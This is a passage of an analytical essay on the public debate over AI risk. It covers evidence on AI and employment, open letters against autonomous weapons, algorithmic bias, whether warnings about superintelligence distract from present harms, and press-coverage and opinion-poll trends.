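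It makes sense to connect the two stages, because a machine that could replace any office worker could also replace an AI researcher, and Good's intelligence explosion starts when machines take over that job. But unemployment might be a poor early warning of superintelligence. Separate, narrow machines could replace drivers, cashiers and call-centre staff without bringing superintelligence closer. And because firms adopt new technology slowly, a laboratory could have a machine capable of most office work years before most offices used one. A government that waited for mass unemployment before preparing for superintelligence might start too late.

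Andrew Yang, an American businessman, built a presidential campaign around the threat that automation posed to jobs. He entered the race for the Democratic nomination in November 2017, and soon told *The New York Times* that self-driving vehicles could destabilise society by putting a million truck drivers out of work. He proposed a "Freedom Dividend" of $1,000 a month for every adult, which would have cost about $3 trillion a year before any savings. He argued that automation had destroyed millions of factory jobs in the states that elected Donald Trump. At a debate in October 2019, his rival Elizabeth Warren replied that bad trade policy was the main cause.

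Musk endorsed Yang in August 2019. Yang withdrew in February 2020 after poor results in the first two states, but he had spent two years talking about automation to voters who would probably never have read Bostrom, and had given them a specific policy to support or oppose. Few of the people who warned about superintelligence had offered the public anything as specific.

### What has happened to jobs

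The first decade of Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" ended in 2023, when American unemployment was lower than when they wrote. This does not refute them, since they had not forecast job losses, but it counts against people who read the 47% as a forecast. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so most of the interesting evidence is more recent.

Employment of young workers seems to have fallen in occupations exposed to AI, meaning those whose tasks AI can do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after adjusting for how each firm was doing. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces people's work instead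 of helping them with it. *Lista*, a Swedish news article from Dagens PS, reports a later Stanford figure of a drop of about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, without the comparison group.

Germany shows a similar pattern. The ifo institute in Munich found that the number of full-time workers aged 20 to 24 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell from 279,000 in mid-2022 to 239,000 in early 2026, according to Infostart's Hungarian news report *Gazdaságkutató* (2026). That was about 34,000 fewer than the institute would otherwise have expected. But total employment in those occupations rose by 1.8%, while it fell by 6.4% in the least exposed ones. The institute's president, Clemens Fuest, saw no general loss of jobs to AI so far.

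French data suggest that experienced workers are affected as well as young ones. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes a count of job advertisements by the credit insurer Coface and a French research group. By the third quarter of 2026, an occupation with 10 percentage points more exposure to AI than others in its sector had 12.4% lower growth in vacancies since the launch of ChatGPT. The gap was about as large for jobs requiring more than four years' experience as for those requiring less than one.

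Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no rise in unemployment among new American graduates in June, July and August 2026, even when they counted graduates who had stopped looking but still wanted a job. This does not necessarily contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop. She would then be missing from the programmers' payroll without being unemployed.

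It is also uncertain how much of this AI caused. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and firms that had hired too many office workers during the pandemic had reasons besides AI to stop hiring. Exposure to AI is not always bad for an occupation, either. A RAND dissertation, *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S.* (2026), found that more exposed occupations had faster employment growth from 2005 to 2023, though chatbots arrived only near the end of that period.

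As of late 2026, there is fairly good evidence that hiring has weakened in exposed occupations, especially for young people, but no sign of mass unemployment. Gates is still concerned, and Fairlie and Wu quote him in 2026 as "especially worried about young people" who will find fewer entry-level jobs.

White-collar workers suffered first, rather than the workers Yang had in mind. Social Europe's *Sweden’s White-Collar Workers Now Bear the Brunt of Unemployment* reports figures from a Swedish trade union confederation showing that, between November 2022 and July 2026, registered unemployment rose by 45% in white-collar occupations and fell by 6% in blue-collar ones. The confederation's researchers stress that an economic downturn also began in 2022. Frey and Osborne had expected the first wave of automation to include most workers in transport and production, along with most office staff.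 Their forecast was more accurate for software engineers, whose work they thought might soon be largely automatable.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

On 28 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, on autonomous weapons. More than a thousand researchers had already signed it, along with Hawking, Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter defined these weapons as ones that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet certain criteria. The definition excluded drones whose human operators make all the targeting decisions.

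The letter's signatories thought engineers could build autonomous weapons "within years, not decades". They feared an arms race, after which these weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Small armed drones don't require the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons do, so terrorists and dictators would soon be able to buy them. The letter asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

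The letter also appealed to researchers' self-interest. It said that, just as most chemists do not want to build chemical weapons, most AI researchers did not want to build AI weapons or let others tarnish their field by building them. The signatories feared the weapons would cause "a major public backlash against AI that curtails its future societal benefits," and thought a ban would protect the field as well as the victims. Atkinson also feared a backlash but blamed the people issuing warnings.

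In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries wrote to the United Nations. Musk signed again, as did Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The founders warned of wars fought faster than people can comprehend and of weapons that hackers could repurpose. They asked governments to find a way to protect everyone from these dangers. Many newspapers reported this as a call for a ban. This shorter letter left out the fear of a backlash, although company founders had even more to lose from one than academics did.

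Some specialists thought a ban would be a mistake. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that a robot might obey the laws of war better than a frightened or vengeful soldier. The letters contain no direct reply to him. Their main argument is about who else would get the weapons, which would remain a worry even if the first armies to use them behaved well.

The weapons letters are evidence against the view that talk of superintelligence crowded out nearer dangers. People who disagreed about superintelligence could evidently work together on weapons. The institute that had warned about superintelligence also organised the 2015 letter, and LeCun signed it even though he dismissed stories of a robot takeover. Toby Walsh, the Australian computer scientist who led the 2017 effort, had argued that machines might never reach superintelligence.

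### Harm that had already happened

Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made the best-known complaint about distraction in a June 2016 *New York Times* article, "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem". She wrote that Musk's and Bostrom's warnings had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and that they distracted people from discrimination in systems already in use. Google's photo app had labelled black people as gorillas. Researchers had found that Google showed women fewer advertisements for highly paid jobs than it showed men. Police forces were using software to decide where to patrol, which could repeatedly send them to the neighbourhoods they already watched most.

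Crawford suggested that these problems were neglected because the loudest voices in the debate about superintelligence belonged to "affluent white men". They had little to fear from biased software, so perhaps they saw an all-powerful machine as the biggest threat, while people who faced discrimination were already in danger. In October 2016 she and the lawyer Ryan Calo repeated the complaint in *Nature* and asked researchers to study how AI systems affect people and places when companies and governments use them.

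Crawford's description of the speakers is broadly fair. Every named person behind the best-known warnings of 2014 to 2019 was a man, and several were very rich. Their sex and wealth may explain why they chose their subject, but do not show that they were wrong about it. A superintelligence that killed everyone would also kill the people harmed by biased software.

One of her examples shows how difficult the present problems are. American courts used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. In May 2016 ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. Its maker replied that the scores were fair, because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

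Both claims can be true. For example, 50 of 100 defendants in one group might reoffend, but only 20 of 100 in another. If a program labels 50 people in the first group as dangerous and is right about 30, and labels 20 in the second and is right about 12, the label is correct 60% of the time in both groups. But the program has wrongly labelled 20 of the 50 people in the first group who won't reoffend, or 40%, and only 8 of the 80 in the second, or 10%. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program generally cannot equalise both kinds of error, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

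This is a small version of Russell's problem of stating completely what people want. It supports Crawford's view that the present deserved more study. It is also a reason to doubt that the two subjects were rivals.

### What markets would select

Pueyo complained that writers on superintelligence treated the danger as a technical one. He supposed that engineers had solved the technical problem and asked what would happen if the machines then worked for companies in an unregulated market.

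His argument depends on competition between firms. A firm can keep and reinvest roughly what is left of its output after wages, payments to its owners, wear on its equipment, and taxes. Firms that keep more can grow faster. If two firms start at the same size and one grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 8%, the second will be about eleven times as large as the first after fifty years. Over time, the economy would therefore be made up of firms that pay as little as possible to anyone, even if nobody had chosen this result.

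With very advanced AI, total wages could fall to almost nothing, or to the minimum people need to live and work. Pueyo expected the rich to lose out too, because machines could replace senior managers, and a firm with no owners to pay would outgrow one that paid dividends. He also rejected Bostrom's reassurance that a tiny share of a vast economy would make everyone rich. If machines and people competed for energy and land, food prices could rise with everything else, and a tiny share might not buy enough to eat.

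The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gave a more popular version of this idea in December 2017. He argued that when people in Silicon Valley imagined a machine that would destroy the world to pursue a single goal, they were describing their own companies.

Pueyo's scenario is deliberately extreme. It assumes that governments give up almost all control over markets, whereas real governments tax, regulate and break up firms. Real firms also pay dividends, partly because their owners can replace managers who refuse. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that competition pushes in this direction, and that people will find the pressure harder to resist once they depend on machines for most decisions. Vinge had made a similar point when he argued that competition would favour machines without safety rules.

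Pueyo proposed moving away from an economy that pursues growth, starting with public scorecards of how firms treat society and the environment. A country that did this alone might lose ground to others, so his plan would need international agreement as much as a ban on AI would. It would also leave the technical problem unsolved, because a democratic government that wanted a superintelligence to serve everyone would still have to know how to build one that did.

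### Do the warnings distract?

The complaint returned in *Nature* and elsewhere after ChatGPT appeared. El Louadi (2025) repeats it in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, where he describes fear of superintelligence as an ideological distraction from surveillance and from the concentration of computing power in a few companies. He claims that this fear diverts funding, helps large firms avoid regulation and persuades the public to accept present harms, but he does not measure any of these effects.

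Warnings about superintelligence could distract from other harms in several ways. People might worry less about bias because they had read about extinction. Newspapers might drop a story about welfare software for one about killer robots. Legislators or donors might divide their time and money differently. The first two effects have a plausible mechanism. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Tegmark's and Bostrom's books contain wonderful stories, which makes their scenarios easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk does not necessarily lie there.

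Only the effect on the public has had a proper experimental test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to human existence, another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

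Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be. Headlines about existential risk raised the rating of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The capability rating for present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third could easily be due to chance. Ratings for present harms should have fallen if the warnings distracted people from them. In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

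The second experiment produced one contrary result: people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, one would expect three or four to look significant by chance, so they applied a stricter standard, which this result narrowly missed. The effect disappeared when they repeated the measurement in the larger third experiment.

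This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or jobs. The paper's title slightly overstates the results, which show no consistent sign of distraction. Participants read the headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the complaint is about years of coverage. They were paid volunteers who had lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT, so they may have had firmer opinions than newspaper readers in 2015. They could also rate both dangers as serious, while an editor with limited space has to leave out one story to run another.

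The experiments could not test effects on legislators and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, accepts that the results count against a simple effect on individuals, but lists funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the questions they leave open. Crawford's original complaint was largely about money and conferences, so Hoes and Gilardi have not refuted her.

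Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 the governor of California signed several bills against deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures and recordings, and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. They also report that President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, that public interest in AI ethics stayed steady or grew, and that AI ethics organisations continued to receive money. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a House of Lords view that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not divert policymakers from more immediate problems.

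These examples show that legislators did not forget about present harms, but they don't show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Perhaps they would have passed stronger laws on bias. The evidence from the 2010s has the same gap. Research on fairness grew quickly while Musk and Hawking were warning about superintelligence, and it had its own conference by 2018, but it might have grown faster without the warnings. There is some reason to doubt that the warnings diverted much money. Musk gave $10 million because he was afraid of superintelligence, and he would probably not have given it to researchers who studied biased advertisements.

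A better test would count hearings, bills and grants on each subject before and after a burst of publicity about superintelligence. Until someone does this convincingly, the claim that such publicity distracts the public from the other subjects is unsupported, and it has not been proven for institutions either.

### Attempts to make peace

In a 2018 paper, Baum argued that the two camps, which he called "presentists" and "futurists", should reconcile. He thought the more important division was between researchers who build AI because it is intellectually interesting and researchers who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists both belong to the second group, he argued, and could work together to make concern for society normal among AI researchers, find techniques that make any AI system more beneficial, and pass laws that improve AI of every kind. Since most researchers and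 officials cared more about the near term, Baum advised futurists to emphasise it too in many cases.

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who directed research centres at Cambridge, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2019 that it was a mistake to separate AI's present problems from its future ones. A method that explains why a program refused someone a loan might also help people understand a much more capable machine. Institutions that learn to regulate today's systems will be better prepared for later ones. Some present problems could also become very large, for example if a dictator used software designed for neighbourhood policing to watch a whole country.

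In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up several questions, such as how advanced the technology is, how soon the effects will come, how certain they are and how extreme. Mass unemployment could come soon and be extreme. Autonomous weapons need no great advance in technology, but their worst effects are very uncertain. Once people ask these questions separately, most subjects in the debate no longer clearly belong to either camp.

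There is also a tactical argument for cooperation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for advocacy and policy groups, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public pressure for regulation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Groups like theirs have an interest in finding messages that work, and people who become concerned may not act on it. But if they are right, someone who fears only superintelligence might still do best to talk to voters about jobs.

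Such proposals cannot remove every conflict. Swoboda and colleagues, who think the distraction claim is mostly unsupported, concede that some measures help with one problem but not the other. For example, removing prejudice from a model's training text may make the model fairer without helping to keep a superintelligence under control. A funder with money for only one project would still have to choose, based on how likely and how close she thought superintelligence was.

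## Whether concern grew in the press and among the public

Some people hoped the warnings would make concern about the danger respectable, and others feared they would cause a panic, but both groups expected a large effect. Newspaper archives and opinion polls give some evidence of the actual effect. Newspapers wrote more about losing control of AI in the 2010s than they had before, but most of their AI coverage was about other things, and much of it was hopeful. Polls found a good deal of worry, but the amount depended heavily on the question, and few pollsters asked the same question twice.

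### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

The longest detailed study of the press is *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast of Stanford University and Eric Horvitz, who had commissioned the AAAI's sceptical panel in 2008. They collected the more than 3 million articles that *The New York Times* published between January 1986 and the middle of 2016, and kept the just over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

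Fast and Horvitz then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, 15 cents for each paragraph they labelled. Three workers separately rated each paragraph on how closely it was related to AI and how pessimistic or optimistic it was about AI's future, using scales from 1 to 5. They also ticked any hopes and concerns they found in it from a list that included better healthcare, lost jobs, military uses and loss of control. The researchers averaged the optimism ratings for each article and called it optimistic if the average was above 3 and pessimistic if it was below 3. A short article could therefore be classed as optimistic if two workers rated it neutral and one rated it mildly optimistic.

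AI's share of the newspaper's articles fell after the AI winter began in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast's summary on HackerNoon, reports a more than fourfold increase between 2009 and 2016. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

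Some specific worries about AI grew in the press. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the mid-2010s. Worry about jobs also increased sharply, while the hope that AI would make work easier became less common. "Doomsday" was among the subject keywords most closely associated with AI articles from 2010 to 2015, as "chess" had been in the late 1990s. In 1988 many articles complained that AI was not making enough progress, but by the 2010s writers mostly mentioned this complaint when describing the field's past.

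Counting frightening articles can give a different picture from measuring the average tone of coverage. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100,000 articles a year, of which 200 are about AI, and 4 of those (2%) mention loss of control. Later, the number of AI articles rises fourfold to 800, out of the same total, and the share of them that mention loss of control triples to 6%. That makes 48 such articles a year, twelve times as many as before. But the other 752 AI articles don't mention loss of control, and most of them may be cheerful. A reader who remembers the frightening articles may think the press has become obsessed with the danger, even if the average tone has changed little. The actual factor for *The New York Times* is not exactly twelve, because Fast and Horvitz measured the tripling from the 1980s and the fourfold rise from 2009.

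The tripling also comes from a small number of cases. The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a few articles could noticeably change a single year's figure. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if even one of the three workers ticked it.

They chose this rule after testing it on a different concern, military uses of AI. They read every paragraph that at least one worker had ticked and judged whether it expressed the concern. When they accepted a single vote, about 81% of the labels were correct. When they required two votes, every label was correct but they lost 41% of the genuine cases, and with three votes they lost 82%. They did not check the paragraphs that none of the three workers had ticked, so nobody knows how many genuine cases those contained. Loss of control is also a vaguer idea than military uses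 of AI, so workers may have made more mistakes with it.

Such mistakes probably did not create the rise. If workers wrongly ticked loss of control about equally often in old and new articles, the real proportional increase would have been larger than the measured one. For example, if mistakes added one percentage point each time, a true fivefold rise from 1% to 5% would look like a threefold rise from 2% to 6%. The ratings of tone are less reliable, since workers agreed only 70% of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic.

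Fast and Horvitz also looked for the trend on Reddit, the discussion site where Gates had answered questions, because one newspaper does not represent the public. They trained a program on the labelled newspaper paragraphs to recognise mentions of loss of control, and ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 that contained the words "artificial intelligence". In a test on 100 posts, about 80% of those it flagged were about loss of control. The share of such posts rose over the five years much as it had in the newspaper. This supports the newspaper finding, but Reddit users often discuss newspaper articles, so some of them may have been reacting to the same stories.

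The steep rise in news coverage of AI began in late 2009, more than four years before Hawking's article, which makes it hard to credit Hawking and Musk with putting AI in the news. Fast and Horvitz are not sure of the cause, but point out that the rise followed the return of neural networks and a front-page story about the AAAI panel's meeting at Asilomar, headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". The panel had wanted to reassure the public, but its meeting led to a story about loss of control.

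Fast wrote in his summary that experts had become more doubtful about rapid progress while the public had become more afraid of it, and he feared that this gap would lead to badly designed regulation. He considered worries about jobs and weapons better founded. But a count of newspaper articles can show only that a fear became more common, not that it was mistaken. Progress after 2016 was also faster than the doubters he had in mind expected.

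### Later studies of the press

Fast and Horvitz stopped collecting articles a few months after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Other researchers continued to 2018, and their results at first seem to contradict one another.

Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, tested the belief that hostile coverage, especially pictures from *The Terminator*, had made people afraid of AI. They called this belief the "Terminator Syndrome" and worried that it discouraged scientists from talking to journalists. They ran Google's sentiment analysis software on news from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for the claim that coverage was negative. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware thesis on three newspapers and a cable news channel, found that most stories were positive, although runaway science was one of the two most common themes.

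Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, found that coverage of benefits and risks was more evenly balanced. They searched five American newspapers from January 2009 to September 2018 for "artificial intelligence", and three trained graduate students classified a sample of 399 articles. About 53% of the articles discussed a benefit of AI and 48% discussed a risk. The gap is even smaller in their more detailed breakdown, where 195 articles mention benefits and 188 mention risks.

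*AI in the headlines* (Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević, 2020) covered 254 articles from 2014 to October 2018. Critical articles outnumbered enthusiastic ones 55 to 26, and the other 173 were balanced or neutral.

Much of this disagreement comes from which articles each study included. Ouchchy and colleagues kept only articles in which a word for AI appeared close to a word such as "ethics" or "moral", and journalists who write about the ethics of a technology usually have a problem in mind. Chuan and colleagues also included reports about new products and company results. *The New York Times* supplied well over half of their articles, so their study is not fully independent of Fast and Horvitz's. Chuan and colleagues report a total of 2,485 articles, but their figures for the five newspapers add up to 2,211.

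Garvey and Maskal's method is the least suited to measuring fear of superintelligence, because software of this kind scores the emotional tone of words. It may rate a sentence such as "this brilliant machine will effortlessly outwit its makers" as positive, and one about AI helping doctors to fight a deadly cancer as negative. Fast and Horvitz had warned that ordinary sentiment analysis does not distinguish optimism from pessimism about the future, which is why they paid people to read the paragraphs. A result for more than sixty years of news can also hide a change in the last few years.

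Press coverage of AI probably changed around 2018. Ethics appeared in 8% of the articles that Chuan and colleagues read from 2017 and in 27% of those from 2018. The number of negative articles also rose, but so did the number of articles of every kind. More than half of the articles on AI ethics that Ouchchy and colleagues found came from roughly the first nine months of 2018. They suggest that the Cambridge Analytica scandal drew attention to misuse of the technology. In that scandal, which was unrelated to superintelligence, a political consultancy had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users.

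These studies found few articles mainly about the danger that Hawking and Musk described. Chuan and colleagues classified 34 of their 399 articles as mainly about threats of any kind. They also rated how specifically each article discussed risks, and found that journalists covered misuse, job losses and privacy in some detail but were vague about threats to human existence. That vagueness would be expected if reporters had little more than a short quotation from Musk to work from. In the articles studied by Ouchchy and colleagues, the most common issues were prejudice (57 articles), privacy (55), decisions that nobody can explain (45) and jobs (39). Neither superintelligence nor extinction was among the ten most common.

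In Britain, companies had much more influence on the news than people who issued warnings. For *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Nielsen and colleagues at Oxford studied eight months of coverage in six British news outlets. The Oxford Martin School summarized the main results in *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other company initiatives, from running shoes to sex robots. A third relied on industry sources, almost twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best way to solve the problem at hand.

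Musk's name appeared in 12% of the British articles. Some of those articles may have been about Tesla's cars, so the figure does not show how often readers saw his warnings. But if even half of the articles that named him repeated the warnings, a regular reader would have come across them fairly often.

Many computer scientists, however, complained privately that reporting was negative and obsessed with "killer robots", according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. It also recalls that the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton had called coverage of AI "sensationalised crap". Lipton was right about many headlines, including those about the open letter of January 2015. But the researchers who complained of a generally hostile press were mostly wrong, at least about the years before 2018. They may have remembered the articles about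 robots better than routine stories about companies' new products because the robot articles annoyed them.

Coverage may have become gloomier since then. *The guarded engagement loop*, a recent article on why people hold back from using AI, cites a large study of headlines around the world. Most headlines were neutral, but more were negative than positive, and outlets in rich countries framed AI negatively about 24% of the time. Headlines are often harsher than the articles under them, so comparing these results with Fast and Horvitz's figures is not a safe basis for concluding that the press had turned against AI.

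### What pollsters asked in the 2010s

Newspaper articles are a poor measure of public opinion. Pollsters began asking about AI as a danger to humanity soon after the first famous warnings, but their questions differed so much that some poll supports almost any claim about public fear.

Two British polls gave very different measures of concern. In a YouGov poll published by the British Science Association in March 2016, 36% of people said AI posed a threat to the long-term survival of humanity, according to Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016). When YouGov asked people in Britain that same year to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, only 5% chose robots or AI, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat to human survival* (2023).

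The same person could give both answers, agreeing that AI is a threat when a pollster asks only about AI, and then choosing nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic as the three most likely causes of extinction. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them. The 36% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many people would accept the idea, and the 5% is closer to how many considered AI one of the main dangers. A newspaper that quoted only the first figure would have misled readers about how frightened people were.

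American polls varied just as much. In April 2019 Scott Rasmussen's firm found that 57% of voters considered AI at least somewhat of a threat to the human race, while 43% did not (reported in Hot Air's *Poll* (2019), a post on a conservative blog). The two answers add up to 100%, so people with no opinion apparently either had to choose a side or weren't counted. Ten months earlier, a more careful survey found that 12% of Americans expected very advanced AI to be extremely bad, possibly to the point of human extinction.

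Two political scientists, Zhang and Dafoe, ran that survey of 2,000 American adults through YouGov in June 2018 and reported it in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They described high-level machine intelligence to respondents and asked how good or bad its effects would be. The term means that machines can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than today's median person at each task (GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* gives the full wording). This is a version of human-level AI, not superintelligence. Besides the 12% who feared the worst, 22% expected the effects to be bad on balance, while 26% expected them to be good or extremely good. The rest expected a neutral result or did not know.

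About 41% of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents supported developing AI in general and 22% opposed it, while 31% supported developing high-level machine intelligence and 27% opposed it. People evidently distinguished between the AI they knew and the machines that researchers might build later. When a poll question mentions only "AI", each respondent has to decide which of these it means.

Some polls asked leading questions. SQS, a software testing company, asked 2,000 British adults about films and TV series that "portray intelligent robots who malfunction and kill humans", and how far away that technology was. IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator?* reported that 45% thought such a scenario likely and 17% very likely. The wording probably put killer robots in respondents' minds, and a company that sells software testing benefits when people worry about malfunctions.

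Headlines could also exaggerate the results of a reasonable poll. A YouGov survey of Americans, taken in the same month as Hawking's BBC interview, found that 38% of people under 30 thought AI would put human life at risk, compared with 17% of those over 65. The article about the survey overstated this finding in its title, *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead to the end of the human race*. The survey also found that 78% of respondents thought scientists would develop full AI some day.

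People worried more about work than about extinction. In the British Science Association's poll, 60% expected robots and AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). In May 2017, the Pew Research Center asked 4,135 American adults about a future in which robots and computers could do many human jobs. 72% were worried and 33% were enthusiastic, with some reporting both. Chuan and colleagues add that 76% of those surveyed feared that such machines would increase inequality.

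Most Europeans had a good opinion of AI but also wanted it controlled. In March 2017, the European Union's regular Eurobarometer survey questioned almost 28,000 people across all member states. Some 61% had a positive view of robots and AI and 30% a negative one, yet 72% agreed that these machines steal people's jobs and 88% that they need careful management. When Zhang and Dafoe put the last statement to Americans in 2018, 82% agreed. A politician in either place who proposed oversight would therefore have had wide support, including from people who liked the technology. But "careful management" is vague enough for almost anyone to support, and most people who agreed with it may never have thought about superintelligence.

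Fast and Horvitz cited the British Science Association's poll, which they date to 2015, and an April 2016 poll by *60 Minutes* and *Vanity Fair* as showing "increasing existential fear". Neither poll could show an increase on its own, and Fast and Horvitz note in the same passage that such polls were recent and that nobody had repeated them over time. CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016) introduced the results with a remark about smart machines "costing millions of people their jobs and livelihoods", as if this were already a fact.

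### The same questions, years later

A few pollsters eventually repeated a question. Monmouth University (2015) telephoned 1,005 American adults between 30 March and 2 April that year and asked how worried they were that intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race. It asked again in January 2023. Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The Eurobarometer returned to robots and AI in spring 2024, but this time asked about their use at work.

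| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, YouGov: what are the likeliest causes of human extinction? | 5% chose robots or AI in 2016 | A rise of 10 points, reported in 2023 |
| United States, Monmouth University: are you worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence? | 44% very or somewhat worried in 2015 | 55% in January 2023 |
| United States, Pew: does more AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited? | 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022 | 52% in August 2023 and 50% in June 2025 |
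| European Union, Eurobarometer: what is your view of robots and AI? | 61% positive in 2017 | 62% positive in 2024, about the workplace |

Worry about AI had clearly increased in Britain and the United States by 2023. Some of the increase in worry about extinction may have come earlier, since Monmouth's two polls were almost eight years apart and don't show when opinions changed in between. But YouGov, after six years of tracking, described the rise it measured as sudden, and Pew's figure barely changed between 2021 and the end of 2022.

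Other American surveys suggest the same. In 2021, 48% of Americans thought the positives of using more AI in everyday life outweighed the negatives, and 29% thought the opposite, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Stevens TechPulse Report* (2021). When Stevens Institute of Technology (2023) repeated its questions about particular benefits, fewer people expected each one. The shares who expected AI to encourage innovation and to protect people in dangerous jobs fell most, by up to 10 points. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a 2025 report in which only 39% of Americans were optimistic about AI, though the 2021 survey asked a different question.

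The European figures hardly changed, so one should be careful about saying that "the public" has turned against AI. The comparison is imperfect because people may welcome a robot at work and still worry about AI elsewhere. But Europeans had heard the same warnings and used the same chatbots as Americans, so neither the warnings nor the chatbots can have had the same effect everywhere.

Worry about jobs may not have grown much in Britain either. A more recent survey by King's College London found that six in ten people expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created. In 2016, about the same share had expected fewer jobs. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that half of those surveyed thought the effects would be worse than a normal recession. Only 24% considered AI positive for humanity, while 39% disagreed. No British poll from the 2010s included that question, so we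 can't tell how much of this pessimism is new.

Pew's question is the best guide to the years since 2023, and its figure has stayed close to one half. The question does not measure fear of superintelligence, since people may be concerned about AI in daily life because of fake pictures of politicians or children using chatbots for homework. These polls also do not show whether the incidents and arguments of 2026 have changed anyone's mind.

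### Warnings, products and events

Nobody appears to have shown that public warnings, rather than products or events, moved opinion in a whole country. Concern rose in 2023, but too much happened at around the same time to isolate the effect of the warnings. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within months a very large number of people had talked to a machine that seemed to understand them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a statement by leading researchers and company heads that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. YouGov mentioned both ChatGPT and this statement when it explained its British result.

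Monmouth found its higher level of worry in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release but before the letter and the statement. Those two warnings therefore cannot explain the increase, though the earlier ones by Hawking and Musk might explain part of it. Pew's December 2022 survey, taken a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, found almost no change from the year before. If ChatGPT did affect Pew's figure, the effect took more than a few weeks to appear, and by August 2023 the letter and the statement had also been published.

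The effects of warnings and products are also hard to separate, because new products prompted some of the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and said that the abilities of recent chatbots had changed his mind about how soon machines might overtake people. If his interviews frightened someone, both the warning and the chatbots that prompted it could be credited. Perhaps both were necessary, since a warning about a machine that nobody has seen is easy to ignore, and many people who used ChatGPT for everyday tasks would not have thought of extinction if nobody had mentioned it.

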